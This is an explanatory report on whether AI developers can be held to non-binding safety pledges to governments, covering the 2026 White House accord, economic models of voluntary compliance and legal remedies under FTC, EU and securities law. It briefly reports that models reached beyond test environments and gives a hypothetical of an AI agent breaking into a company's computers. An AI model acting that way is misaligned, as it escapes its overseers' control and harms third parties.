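# Holding companies to non-binding promises made to governments

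## What is a soft-law pledge, and what would holding a company to it involve?

Companies often promise governments that they will do things no law requires. Lawyers call these promises soft law. A chemical manufacturer may promise to cut its emissions, or a social network to take down illegal posts faster. Since 2023 the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made several such promises, mostly about safety testing and security. No court can enforce these promises as they stand, so it is unclear what happens to a company that breaks one, or whether anyone outside the company would find out.

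On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a document at the White House. Called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, it has one page of text and one of signatures. The companies promised internal controls on their most advanced models, with outside auditors and a board committee to check them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

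Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text. Those passages give no date by which an auditor must start work and don't define what makes an auditor independent. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board. If one of the six companies never hired an auditor, or hired one and ignored the findings, the public might never find out. No official is responsible for deciding whether a company broke its word, and the company would face no penalty under the accord even if an official decided that it had. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but he named no members.

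### Soft law, pledges and their neighbours

Soft law means written norms that are meant to guide conduct but that no court can enforce as such. The term comes from international law, where states often sign declarations that they do not want a court to apply. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that softness is a matter of degree, and that an arrangement can be weak in obligation (how far it binds), precision (how exactly it describes the required conduct) or delegation (whether a third party can interpret and apply it). The White House accord is fairly precise about which bodies inside and around a company should do the checking, but it is weak in obligation and delegates no power to a third party.

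A pledge is a specific promise about future conduct that a company makes to a government, or at a government's request, without a legal duty to keep it. The term is narrower than "soft law". A signatory is a company that has publicly put its name to a pledge or code.

A soft-law pledge can look like an industry code, a contract or a statute, though on paper it differs from all three. In an industry code, companies make promises to one another and to the public, and a trade association usually maintains the text. A contract binds both sides, and a government that has bought something under one can sue or withhold payment if the supplier fails to deliver. A statute applies whether or not the company agreed to it. In practice, the categories can overlap. No company has to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but signing gives a company a recognised way to show that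 it meets its duties under a statute, the EU's AI Act. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to new models before release. These agreements took the form of a negotiated bargain, though no statute required either company to enter one. The White House accord itself has some features of an industry code, since the six companies agreed to meet regularly and write the detailed safety standards themselves.

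### Why governments ask and companies agree

The most obvious reason for a government to ask for a pledge is that it is faster than passing a law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, with most of its requirements taking effect later. In the United States, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies in May 2023, and eleven weeks later seven companies had made commitments to the White House.

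A government may also lack the votes for a law, or not want one. In September 2026, Congress was at an impasse, Trump opposed federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, as Duball reported. Officials who do not understand a technology well enough to write rules for it can also ask the people who build it to propose some. Trump came close to saying this when he told reporters it would be hard for an outsider to get into the models because they're "very complex."

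One obvious reason for companies to agree is reputation, since a joint promise at the White House is an easy way to respond to public concern. In the weeks before the signing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September 2026, cited by The Straits Times, found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

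Another reason to sign a pledge is to influence later rules. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. If Congress does so, it will probably start from standards that the companies drafted. Finally, a pledge can delay regulation, because legislators have less reason to act when they see an industry already acting. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the day as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

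Observers disagree about whether this is a fair exchange. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, but said it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, argued instead that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the harm. They disagree largely about whether anything short of law can make a company answer for a promise, and judging that requires knowing what answering for a promise involves.

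### The four parts of accountability

The usual starting point is the definition of accountability that the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Those consequences need only be possible. The obligation to explain can also be informal, so the definition does not exclude soft law.

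Bovens had public officials and institutions chiefly in mind, and for these there is usually some agreed idea of what they ought to be doing. With a pledge nobody can take that for granted. It is therefore useful to split accountability into four parts:

- **A standard** clear enough that a company can break it.
- **Information** about what the company in fact did.
- **A judge**, meaning some person or body that compares the conduct with the standard and reaches a view. This need not be a court.
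- **A consequence** that the company would rather avoid.

If any of the four is missing, the others lose most of their value. Information is often the hardest to get, since the relevant conduct happens inside the company. On the day of the White House signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders learned about this because the newspaper had obtained internal company emails, and a system of accountability cannot rely on that happening.

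Another problem is whether the judge is independent. A government that asked for a pledge and took credit for it has some reason not to announce that the pledge has failed. It may also have other ties to the signatories. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord, and he and his wife gave US$25 million in 2025 to a political action committee aligned with Trump, according to election records cited by The Straits Times. The donation does not prove that the administration would treat OpenAI leniently, but it is a reason to prefer a judge without such ties.

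Much depends on how a pledge is worded, as two promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments show. Sixteen companies signed the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Such a document, called a frontier safety framework, states how a developer will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below certain thresholds.

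The promise to publish does well on the first two parts. Anyone with an internet connection can check whether a company published a document by the deadline, though people can still disagree about whether a thin document counts as a framework. The Seoul text includes no provision for a judge, but the question is easy enough for journalists and researchers to judge themselves. The text also includes no consequence for missing the deadline.

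The promise to stop is much more demanding, but it does worse on nearly every count. Each company sets its own thresholds and can rewrite them, though it is supposed to take outside views into account. The evidence of a breach would be test results that only the company holds, perhaps for a model it never released. The company also judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. As with the promise to publish, the text provides no penalty. A company could break this more important promise without anyone being able to prove it, whereas everyone would notice if it published its framework a week late. The conduct that matters most for safety tends to be the hardest to describe in terms an outsider can check, so anyone drafting a pledge has to choose between covering that conduct and keeping the terms easy to check.

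### The levers

A lever is anything that gives a company more to lose by breaking a pledge or more to gain by keeping it. Some levers do this directly, while others make a breach easier to see, which makes consequences more likely. The table lists the main levers and the part of accountability each supplies.

| Lever | How it works | Part supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Published framework | The company turns a general promise into written procedures of its own | Standard |
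| Tracker | A public project records or scores whether signatories have kept a pledge | Information, judge |
| Third-party audit | An outside body, which the company may or may not pay, examines compliance | Information, judge |
| Naming and shaming | Someone publicly identifies a company as having broken its word, so that others will penalise it | Consequence |
| Legal action under existing law | A regulator or an injured party sues under a law already in force | Judge, consequence |
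| Regulatory threat | A government lets companies expect legislation if voluntary action fails | Consequence |
| Public purchasing | A government favours suppliers that keep the pledge | Consequence |
| Conversion | A legislature or regulator turns the content of the pledge into a legal duty | Potentially all four |

Conversion is the only lever in the table that supplies everything needed to hold a company to a pledge, so most of the others depend on one another. A tracker can show that a company broke its pledge, but this changes little if no customer, investor or official cares. A regulatory threat works only if someone can detect the breach and the threat is credible. The signatories' remark about future laws was a weak threat because the president who signed alongside them opposed such laws.

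A pledge is by definition not enforceable, so a court cannot order a company to keep one. Legal action may still be possible, because a public promise is also a statement to customers, and a false statement can be unlawful in its own right. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading business statements under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a power known as its deception authority. Duball noticed that when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

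### AI pledges to governments, July 2023 to December 2026

The main pledges, together with a few government-sponsored codes that companies can choose to follow, are these:

- **21 July 2023:** Seven US companies make voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and transparency.
- **12 September 2023:** Eight more companies join the White House commitments.
- **27 September 2023:** Canada launches a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI.
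- **30 October 2023:** The G7 governments publish the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for AI developers.
- **2 November 2023:** At Bletchley Park in England, leading developers agree to let governments help test their models.
- **21 May 2024:** Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- **29 August 2024:** Anthropic and OpenAI agree to give the US AI Safety Institute early access to models.
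- **25 September 2024:** More than a hundred companies sign the EU's AI Pact, ahead of the AI Act's deadlines.
- **10 July 2025:** The European Commission publishes the code of practice for general-purpose AI, and companies begin to sign.
- **February 2026:** At a summit in New Delhi, developers make commitments on usage data and multilingual testing.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House accord.
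- **4 December 2026:** The Ditchley Foundation publishes the Dumfries House Principles.

The Dumfries House Principles are a borderline case. In September 2026 King Charles III brought AI industry leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private talks between leaders, ran confidential discussions over the following months and published the resulting principles on the day of a reception at Buckingham Palace. There are ten principles (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*), and they call for AI to serve people and the environment, "prudence at the frontier", human accountability, and a fair sharing of benefits and burdens.

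It is doubtful whether this is a pledge to a government. The king is head of state but does not govern, although Faisal (2026) reports in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attended the September meeting. More importantly, it is hard to say who promised anything. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon as contributors, but Faisal notes that there is no list of signatories. George Osborne of OpenAI said that the company welcomed the principles, which is less than a promise to follow them.

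The principles therefore score lower on the four parts of accountability than the White House accord, which at least has six signatures and a requirement to hire an auditor. Their publisher described them as values and limits "against which we might judge our choices" and did not intend them as regulation, which leaves the judging to the people who make the choices. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, also welcomed the principles, but said that engineers still have to put them into practice, including by settling who is accountable at each stage of an AI system's life.

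## Why would a company keep a promise nobody can enforce?

Breaking a non-binding pledge carries no penalty in itself, so a company that keeps a burdensome one must either expect to lose something by breaking it or have some other reason to keep it. Economists have mostly studied the expected losses, usually in pollution control, where firms and governments have signed hundreds of voluntary agreements since the early 1990s. Their models explain why companies sign pledges better than why they keep them, a gap that matters for AI pledges.

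### The threat of a law

A company may keep a promise because doing so costs less than the law that would replace it. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator that offers a polluting firm an agreement. If the firm refuses, the legislature may or may not impose a binding mandate. The firm will accept any agreement that costs it no more than the mandate's cost multiplied by the probability that the mandate is imposed. If the mandate would cost the firm 100 million dollars, the firm will spend up to 30 million voluntarily when the probability is 30%, but only up to 5 million when it is 5%. The harm that the pollution does to other people affects the firm's decision only to the extent that it makes legislators more likely to act.

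The regulator has its own reasons to settle. In an earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli showed that a regulator and a single firm can always find an agreement that both prefer to taking their chances with the legislature, though it may be a weak one. SRCC's *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching notes on a textbook by the economist Charles Kolstad, gives the example of a cement firm. A mandate would make the firm remove 40 units of pollution at a cost of 20 a unit, or 800. If the firm could choose its own methods, it would cost only 10 a unit. With a 50% chance of a mandate, refusing an agreement has an expected cost of 400, so the firm would agree to remove up to 40 units, as much as the law would require. But the regulator, facing the same uncertainty, would settle for as few as 10. The same threat can therefore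 produce a pledge anywhere from a quarter as strong as the law to equally strong, depending on which side bargains better.

All this assumes that a firm that signs will also comply. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) drops that assumption, because almost no agreement of this kind is legally binding. If the firm breaks its word, the regulator can only ask for the law, which takes time. In Glachant's model, the firm complies only if the cost of complying now is no more than δ times the combined cost of the law and of lobbying to soften it, where δ is between 0 and 1 and measures how much the firm cares about future costs. Suppose the law would cost $100 million and the lobbying $10 million. A patient firm with a δ of 0.9 would spend up to $99 million on keeping its word, while an impatient one with a δ of 0.5 would spend up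 to $55 million. A sufficiently impatient firm may sign with no intention of complying, just to postpone the law. AI developers have reason to be impatient because they are racing one another to release the next model.

The threatened law also has to be worse for the company than the pledge. Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, imagined a farmer who can meet a water-quality target voluntarily. If he misses it, he saves one period's costs but faces a permanent tax from the next period. If compliance costs 20,000 dollars a year and the tax would add 5,000 a year on top, he complies as long as he discounts future costs by less than 25% a year. If the tax regime cost him no more than compliance, he would always do better to wait. By the same logic, threatening to write a pledge into law word for word is weak, which is a second reason the White House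 signatories' talk of codifying their own steps put little pressure on them.

### Heading off a stricter law

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) showed that firms can pre-empt a law without waiting for a regulator to make an offer, by restraining themselves enough that the public no longer finds the law worth campaigning for. They also found evidence that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals as the threat of regulation grew, using membership of conservation groups as a stand-in for that threat.

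Whether self-regulation is good for the public depends on what the public would have got without it. Suppose a law would be worth 50 million dollars to the public, and winning it would take 20 million in campaigning. A voluntary cut worth 30 million makes the campaign pointless, because it leaves the public as well off as the law would have after campaign costs. The firm may also save money. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, counting the cost of influencing policy.

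The calculation changes if the company only promises the cut. Once campaigners stop, the company can let the promise lapse, and a new campaign would cost another 20 million. The public may also get very little when campaigning is expensive, because a token gesture is then enough to stop it. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, cite the voluntary climate programmes that George W. Bush's administration set up in place of mandatory rules.

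Lobbying complicates the comparison between pledges and legislation, because the alternative to a pledge is the law that would pass after companies had lobbied over it. Glachant (2007), in *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, found that an unenforceable agreement can serve the public better than legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither the firm nor the regulator discounts the future heavily. AI companies may well be effective lobbyists, but it is doubtful that they give the future enough weight to meet the second condition.

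### Free riders and clubs

Most AI pledges have several signatories. If enough of them behave well, the law stays away from all of them, including any that did nothing. Enjoying that benefit while leaving the cost to others is called free riding. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, illustrate it with two identical firms that each emit 10 units of pollution. The regulator wants to bring the total down from 20 to 16 and will tax both firms if they miss the target. If both take part, each cuts 2 units. If only one does, it has to cut all 4. The firms' profits, in dollars, are these:

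| | Firm B takes part | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A takes part** | A 96, B 96 | A 84, B 100 |
| **Firm A does not** | A 100, B 84 | A 64, B 64 |

Firm A earns more by staying out if firm B takes part, but if B stays out, A would rather make the whole cut than pay the tax. So one firm makes the whole cut and the other makes none. They still meet the target, but they earn 184 between them instead of the 192 they would have earned by splitting the cut equally.

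This fairly cheerful result depends on one firm being able to make up for another. That is possible with tonnes of pollution but not with most AI safety measures, because one developer's careful testing does not make a rival's model safe. Free riding may also prevent an agreement altogether, as Segerson and Miceli noted in their working paper. Even when the companies do agree, the least willing may set the terms. Glachant describes a model by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti in which the firm that takes the hardest line largely determines the outcome for everyone.

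Another problem with joint pledges is adverse selection, meaning that they attract the wrong companies. Poor performers may sign to shield themselves from criticism. Or, according to the SRCC notes, the best performers may be the most likely to sign because they already do most of what the pledge involves, so it would change nothing. Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel (2020), in *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms’ Environmental Strategies*, reviewed the management research and concluded that voluntary pressure alone is unlikely to improve environmental results much.

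Prakash and Potoski are more hopeful in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*. They treat a voluntary programme as a club whose members behave better than the law requires and in return benefit from the programme's good name with customers, regulators and others whose opinion matters to them. One member can use the name without using it up, and the club can deny it to outsiders. The absence of a law, by contrast, benefits every company in the industry. The club's good name therefore gives a company a reason to join even if it would benefit from the absence of a law without joining.

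A company that joins a voluntary program may be tempted to enjoy the good reputation without doing the work. If enough members do this, the reputation becomes worthless and the honest members lose the benefit they joined for. Potoski and Prakash list three "swords" that can prevent this: outside audits, publication of results, and sanctions. They studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, and found that American facilities that joined spent less time in breach of environmental law and released less toxic pollution as a result.

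Sanctions and strict rules, however, put companies off joining. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe this tension in programmes run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which has to attract members while upholding standards. The problem is worse for trade associations, because they depend on members' fees and, as Nash points out in *Industry Codes of Practice*, a member under pressure can quit. Competition law may also make it risky for companies to punish one another. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, effective programmes get round this by relying on campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which began with neither effective outside inspection nor sanctions, became a well-known test of free riding.

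A club can also weaken its rules after it has earned a good reputation, because reputations change slowly. Potoski and Prakash suggest giving outsiders a say in the rules or requiring a large majority to amend them. The Seoul commitments have no such protection, since each company can rewrite its own risk thresholds.

### Persuasion with force behind it

A new law is a clumsy threat if it is the only one the government has. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators have a range of responses, which they drew as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator tries to persuade companies. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up one step at a time, from a warning letter to a civil fine, then criminal prosecution, and finally the loss of the company's licence. Most cases should end at the base, because companies know about the penalties at the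 top. A regulator that can only make a polite request or close a company down will seldom close one down, and companies know this.

The White House accord has little beyond the base of such a pyramid, and adding the upper steps would probably require an Act of Congress.

Political scientists call the wider idea self-regulation in the shadow of hierarchy, where hierarchy means the state's power to command. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert, who studied self-regulation by European industry, argued in 2008 that the prospect of legislation gives companies a strong reason to regulate themselves. Aragón-Correa and colleagues reviewed research that likewise found managers do more for the environment when they expect stronger regulation. Governments probably have to act on such threats occasionally for companies to believe them. Germany did so in 2017, when it passed a law on internet platforms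 after a voluntary agreement had disappointed ministers.

### An illustrative inequality

Most of these ideas fit into one line. The inequality below is an original illustration and does not come from any of the works above. A company keeps its pledge if

**K ≤ d × (R + qM + F)**

where:

- **K** is the cost of keeping the pledge
- **d** is the chance that someone notices a breach
- **R** is the value of the reputation the company would then lose
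- **q** is how much a noticed breach raises the chance of a mandate
- **M** is what the mandate would cost the company
- **F** is the expected legal penalty, for example for misleading customers.

Let K be 20, R 10, M 100 and F 5, all in millions of dollars, and let q be 0.1. A noticed breach then costs the company 10 + 10 + 5 = 25. If d is 0.5, the expected loss is 12.5, which is less than 20, so the company breaks the pledge. If d is 0.9, the expected loss is 22.5, so the company keeps it. The expected loss equals K when d is 0.8.

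If there is no threat of a law (q = 0), the company loses only 15 when a breach is noticed, so it breaks its pledge even if it is certain to be caught. With these numbers, no amount of auditing or tracking would make the company keep its pledge without the threat of a law.

Here q is the amount by which a breach raises the chance of a mandate. It differs from the probability in Segerson and Miceli's model, which is the chance of a mandate if there is no agreement. If a law is coming whatever the company does, or will never come, q is zero. Companies can also free ride, since a breach by one raises the expected costs of all. If six signatories would each pay 100 million under a mandate, a breach with a q of 0.1 costs the group an expected 60 million, but the company responsible counts only its own 10 million.

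The inequality makes some predictions that evidence could contradict:

- Companies should keep cheap promises more often than expensive ones, and promises that outsiders can check more often than those they can't. A promise to publish a safety framework should do better than a promise to hold back a dangerous model.
- Compliance should fall when a threatened law dies, perhaps after an election, even though the wording of the pledge stays the same.
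- Better monitoring should help most where a noticed breach would be expensive.
- In a joint pledge, companies the public has barely heard of should lapse first. A European survey that Dawson and Segerson quote did find a lot of free riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements made through trade associations.

### What the inequality leaves out

Nobody outside a company knows most of these numbers, and the company itself may be guessing at R and q. The numbers can also change. For an AI developer, much of K comes from falling behind rivals while it tests a model, so K falls if the rivals keep the pledge too. M can be negative, because some companies would welcome a law that hurts their competitors more than it hurts them.

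The inequality also assumes that a company decides as one person would, by weighing costs and benefits. In practice, staff who care about a pledge can argue for it, threaten to resign, or leak evidence of a breach, which raises both d and R. Executives' attitudes also differ, and Aragón-Correa and colleagues report strong agreement among researchers that managers' attitudes affect how a firm responds to environmental rules. Potoski and Prakash add that some firms comply because their peers regard it as normal, and that others fail because they lack the people or knowledge to do what they promised. A bigger threat would do little to change the behavior of a company that doesn't know how to run the tests.

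Sincere belief causes a different problem. A company that thinks a safety measure is worth having will keep its pledge without any threat, and an observer may wrongly credit the pledge or whatever lever was in use at the time. Prakash and Potoski tried to estimate what ISO 14001 members would have achieved had they not joined, using data on a large number of American facilities. A similar estimate would be hard to make for AI, because there are only a few leading developers and most of them have signed something.

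## Can existing law punish a broken pledge?

A pledge itself is unenforceable, but a court may be able to punish a company for what it said about the pledge. Suppose an AI developer promises the White House that outside experts will test its models before release, repeats the promise on its chatbot's sales page, and then releases a model that nobody outside the company has tested. The promise on the sales page is an ordinary business statement, and it is now false. Statements like this one account for most of F, the expected legal penalty in the inequality above.

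### Why the promise itself is hard to enforce

A government suing over the promise itself would probably start with contract law. In the United States, a contract generally requires each side to give something in exchange for what it gets, which lawyers call consideration. In most AI pledges the government gives nothing. It does not agree to buy anything, and officials could hardly promise to hold off legislation, because they cannot bind a future Congress. The White House also called the 2023 commitments voluntary, which makes it hard to argue that the companies meant to be legally bound.

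Members of the public have an even weaker claim because they were not parties to the promise. Courts let outsiders enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give them that right. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), a county sued drug manufacturers for allegedly overcharging its clinics in breach of agreements with the federal government. The US Supreme Court held that the county could not sue, even though the price limits existed to help such clinics.

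Promissory estoppel lets a court enforce a promise made without consideration (something given in exchange). The company must have had reason to expect that someone would rely on the promise, someone must have relied on it, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. A government could argue that it relied on a pledge by not legislating. But it would have to show that a law would otherwise have passed, and a judge might see no injustice, because the legislature is still free to pass one. Most members of the public have not relied on an AI pledge, because they have never read one.

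Even someone who gave money because of a promise can lose in court. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, alleging that it deceived him by taking his money and then abandoning its nonprofit mission. A jury decided in 2026 that he had waited too long to sue, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026). The verdict does not settle whether he could have won if he had sued earlier.

A government is better placed to hold a company to a promise when the company needs something from it. In October 2025, OpenAI wanted to restructure, and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had authority over its charitable assets. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he announced that his office had secured concessions after a year-and-a-half investigation and "extensive negotiations". He said that OpenAI would stay in California and that "safety will be prioritized". A promise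 negotiated this way is closer to a contract than an ordinary pledge is, though a promise to prioritise safety would be hard to enforce in any form.

### The FTC's test for deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices. The FTC's 1983 policy statement sets out three elements of deception. First, there must be a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers. Second, the FTC considers how a consumer acting reasonably would understand it or, if the company is addressing a particular group such as teenagers, how a reasonable member of that group would. Third, the claim must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material. It does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone.

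This test is hard to apply to promises about the future, because a sincere promise does not become a lie when the company later changes its mind. The problem mostly disappears if the company keeps advertising the promise after breaking it. In its cases over Safe Harbor, a scheme for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States, the FTC charged companies that still advertised memberships they had allowed to lapse. A company that openly withdraws a pledge before acting against it has a much better defence. The FTC's deception authority is therefore more useful for stopping companies from lying about their pledges than for forcing companies to keep them.

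The FTC's ban on deceptive practices also protects only consumers. If an AI agent breaks into the computers of a business that never dealt with its developer, the developer may not have misled anyone there. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. But an unfairness case does not require a misleading statement, so the pledge would matter little.

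### Why the first breach is usually cheap

The FTC has no general power to fine companies for a first deceptive statement. Usually the FTC drafts a complaint and the company settles by accepting an order, which typically lasts 20 years. The order forbids the company to repeat the misrepresentation and may require a compliance programme and regular outside assessments.

If a company breaks the order, the government can ask a federal court for civil penalties, which in 2025 went up to $53,088 per violation. Each day of a continuing breach can count as a separate violation, so 100 days would cost at most about $5.3 million, a very small sum for a leading AI developer. But if a court counted one violation for each of a million misled customers, the theoretical maximum would be about $53 billion. A court is unlikely to award that much, but the possibility gives the FTC a strong position in settlement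 talks.

The FTC used to recover money for consumers by going straight to federal court, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled that the statute the agency relied on did not allow this. The FTC can still seek refunds through a slower process if it proves that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies that break a specific FTC rule can also face penalties for a first violation, but no such rule covers AI safety pledges.

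Only the FTC can sue under Section 5, so enforcement depends on whether it wants to act. In December 2025 it set aside a year-old order against Rytr, a maker of AI writing tools, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. But the day after Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies at the White House signing, Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) reported that the FTC was investigating AI developers. Curi's *Scoop* (2026) reported that the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) adds that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials, the last of which the FTC would need for a deception case. This account of the demands comes from one unnamed person, and such a demand only gathers evidence.

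### The European rule on broken codes

The EU has a specific rule on broken codes of conduct. Under Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC), a company's failure to honour a code it has undertaken to follow can count as misleading consumers. The commitment must be "not aspirational but … firm and … capable of being verified", and the company must have indicated in its dealings with consumers that the code binds it. The breach must also be likely to lead the average consumer to make a purchase, or a similar decision, they would not otherwise have made.

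The directive defines a code as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by national law, that sets out how participating companies will behave. An AI pledge could plausibly meet this definition even if a government helped to write it, but no court seems to have ruled on the point.

Article 6(2)(b) makes the broken commitment part of the misleading practice, so it suits pledges better than the American test. But a company that signs a pledge at a summit can avoid the article by never mentioning the pledge to customers. The directive also covers only sales to consumers, so it doesn't help a bank that bought an AI system because of the developer's safety promises.

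National authorities enforce the directive and can fine a company for a first breach. When they act together against an infringement affecting several EU countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries. A developer with an annual turnover of €2 billion there could face a fine of €80 million.

Under a 2024 amendment to EU law, a company that advertises its future environmental performance risks being found to have misled consumers unless it has published a detailed plan with measurable targets and an independent expert regularly checks its progress. No equivalent rule covers promises about AI safety.

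### Two AI promises put to the tests

In July 2023, the companies that made commitments to the White House promised to prioritise research on the societal risks of AI and to carry out internal and external security testing of their systems before release. Imagine a company that sells chatbot subscriptions in the United States and the EU. Its sales page says that it has signed these commitments and follows them. It then spends almost nothing on this research and releases a model that no outsider has tested, without changing the page.

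| Question | Prioritising research on societal risks | External testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| **FTC:** is the claim likely to mislead? | Probably not, as nobody has said how much research is enough | Yes, once the untested model is on sale |
| **FTC:** how would a reasonable consumer understand it? | As a statement of good intentions | As a fact about the product |
| **FTC:** is it material? | Doubtful | Presumably, as an express claim about safety |
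| **EU:** is the commitment firm and verifiable? | No | Yes, if the authority can see the test records |
| **EU:** has the company told consumers that it is bound? | Yes | Yes |
| **EU:** would the breach affect a consumer's decision? | Unlikely | Plausible |
| **Likely result** | No case under either test | A reasonable case under both |

On the testing promise, the company would probably argue that people choose chatbots for their price and quality, and that hardly anyone knows about external testing. An authority could reply that the company put the claim on its sales page because it thought the claim would attract customers. The company might also have paid a contractor to look at the model for an afternoon. Whether that is enough is open to argument, because the promise to do external testing is short, even though it is the more exact of the two promises.

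Even a precise promise may not matter to consumers. Few people would cancel a chatbot subscription because a company missed the Seoul deadline for publishing its safety framework, so that breach might fail the materiality test.

### What companies tell investors

Investors are more likely than consumers to care about a broken safety pledge, because it could lead to an expensive accident or a ban. A US securities regulation, Rule 10b-5, forbids materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that, for events that may never happen, courts should consider both the probability of the event and its size. A 1% chance of an accident that would cost a company $50 billion has an expected cost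 of $500 million, so it may well be material. Investors who sue under the rule must also show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the deception caused their losses.

Companies accused of misleading investors often reply that the statement was puffery, meaning it was too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over breaches of an ethics code that the company had promoted. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, because the code expressed aspirations and promoting it did not imply that everyone had complied. An AI company would no doubt make the same argument about a pledge to develop AI responsibly.

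Investors in the coal company Massey Energy did better. Massey had told them that safety was its priority and had published accident rates that compared well with the industry average. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, a judge allowed the investors' claims to proceed, and they later settled for $265 million. The investors could challenge specific accident rates as false, but AI pledges rarely produce comparable numbers.

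A 1995 statute also protects companies' forecasts and plans, known as forward-looking statements. A company can usually avoid liability if it labels such a statement properly and includes meaningful warnings, or if investors cannot prove that it knew the statement was false. This protection may cover a promise to appoint an outside auditor by June, but not a claim to have already appointed one.

However, the statute does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, in which a company first sells shares to the public. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 also makes the company liable for material falsehoods in its registration statement, the document it files before the sale, even if they were honest mistakes. These rules now matter to AI developers because Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, and the parent companies of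 Google and several other signatories are already publicly traded.

The sums at stake in a shareholder suit could be far larger than an FTC penalty. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI puts the company's value at more than $850 billion. If OpenAI were a listed company worth $850 billion and its shares fell 5% when a breach became public, shareholders would lose $42.5 billion. Only those who had bought shares while the false statement affected the price could claim.

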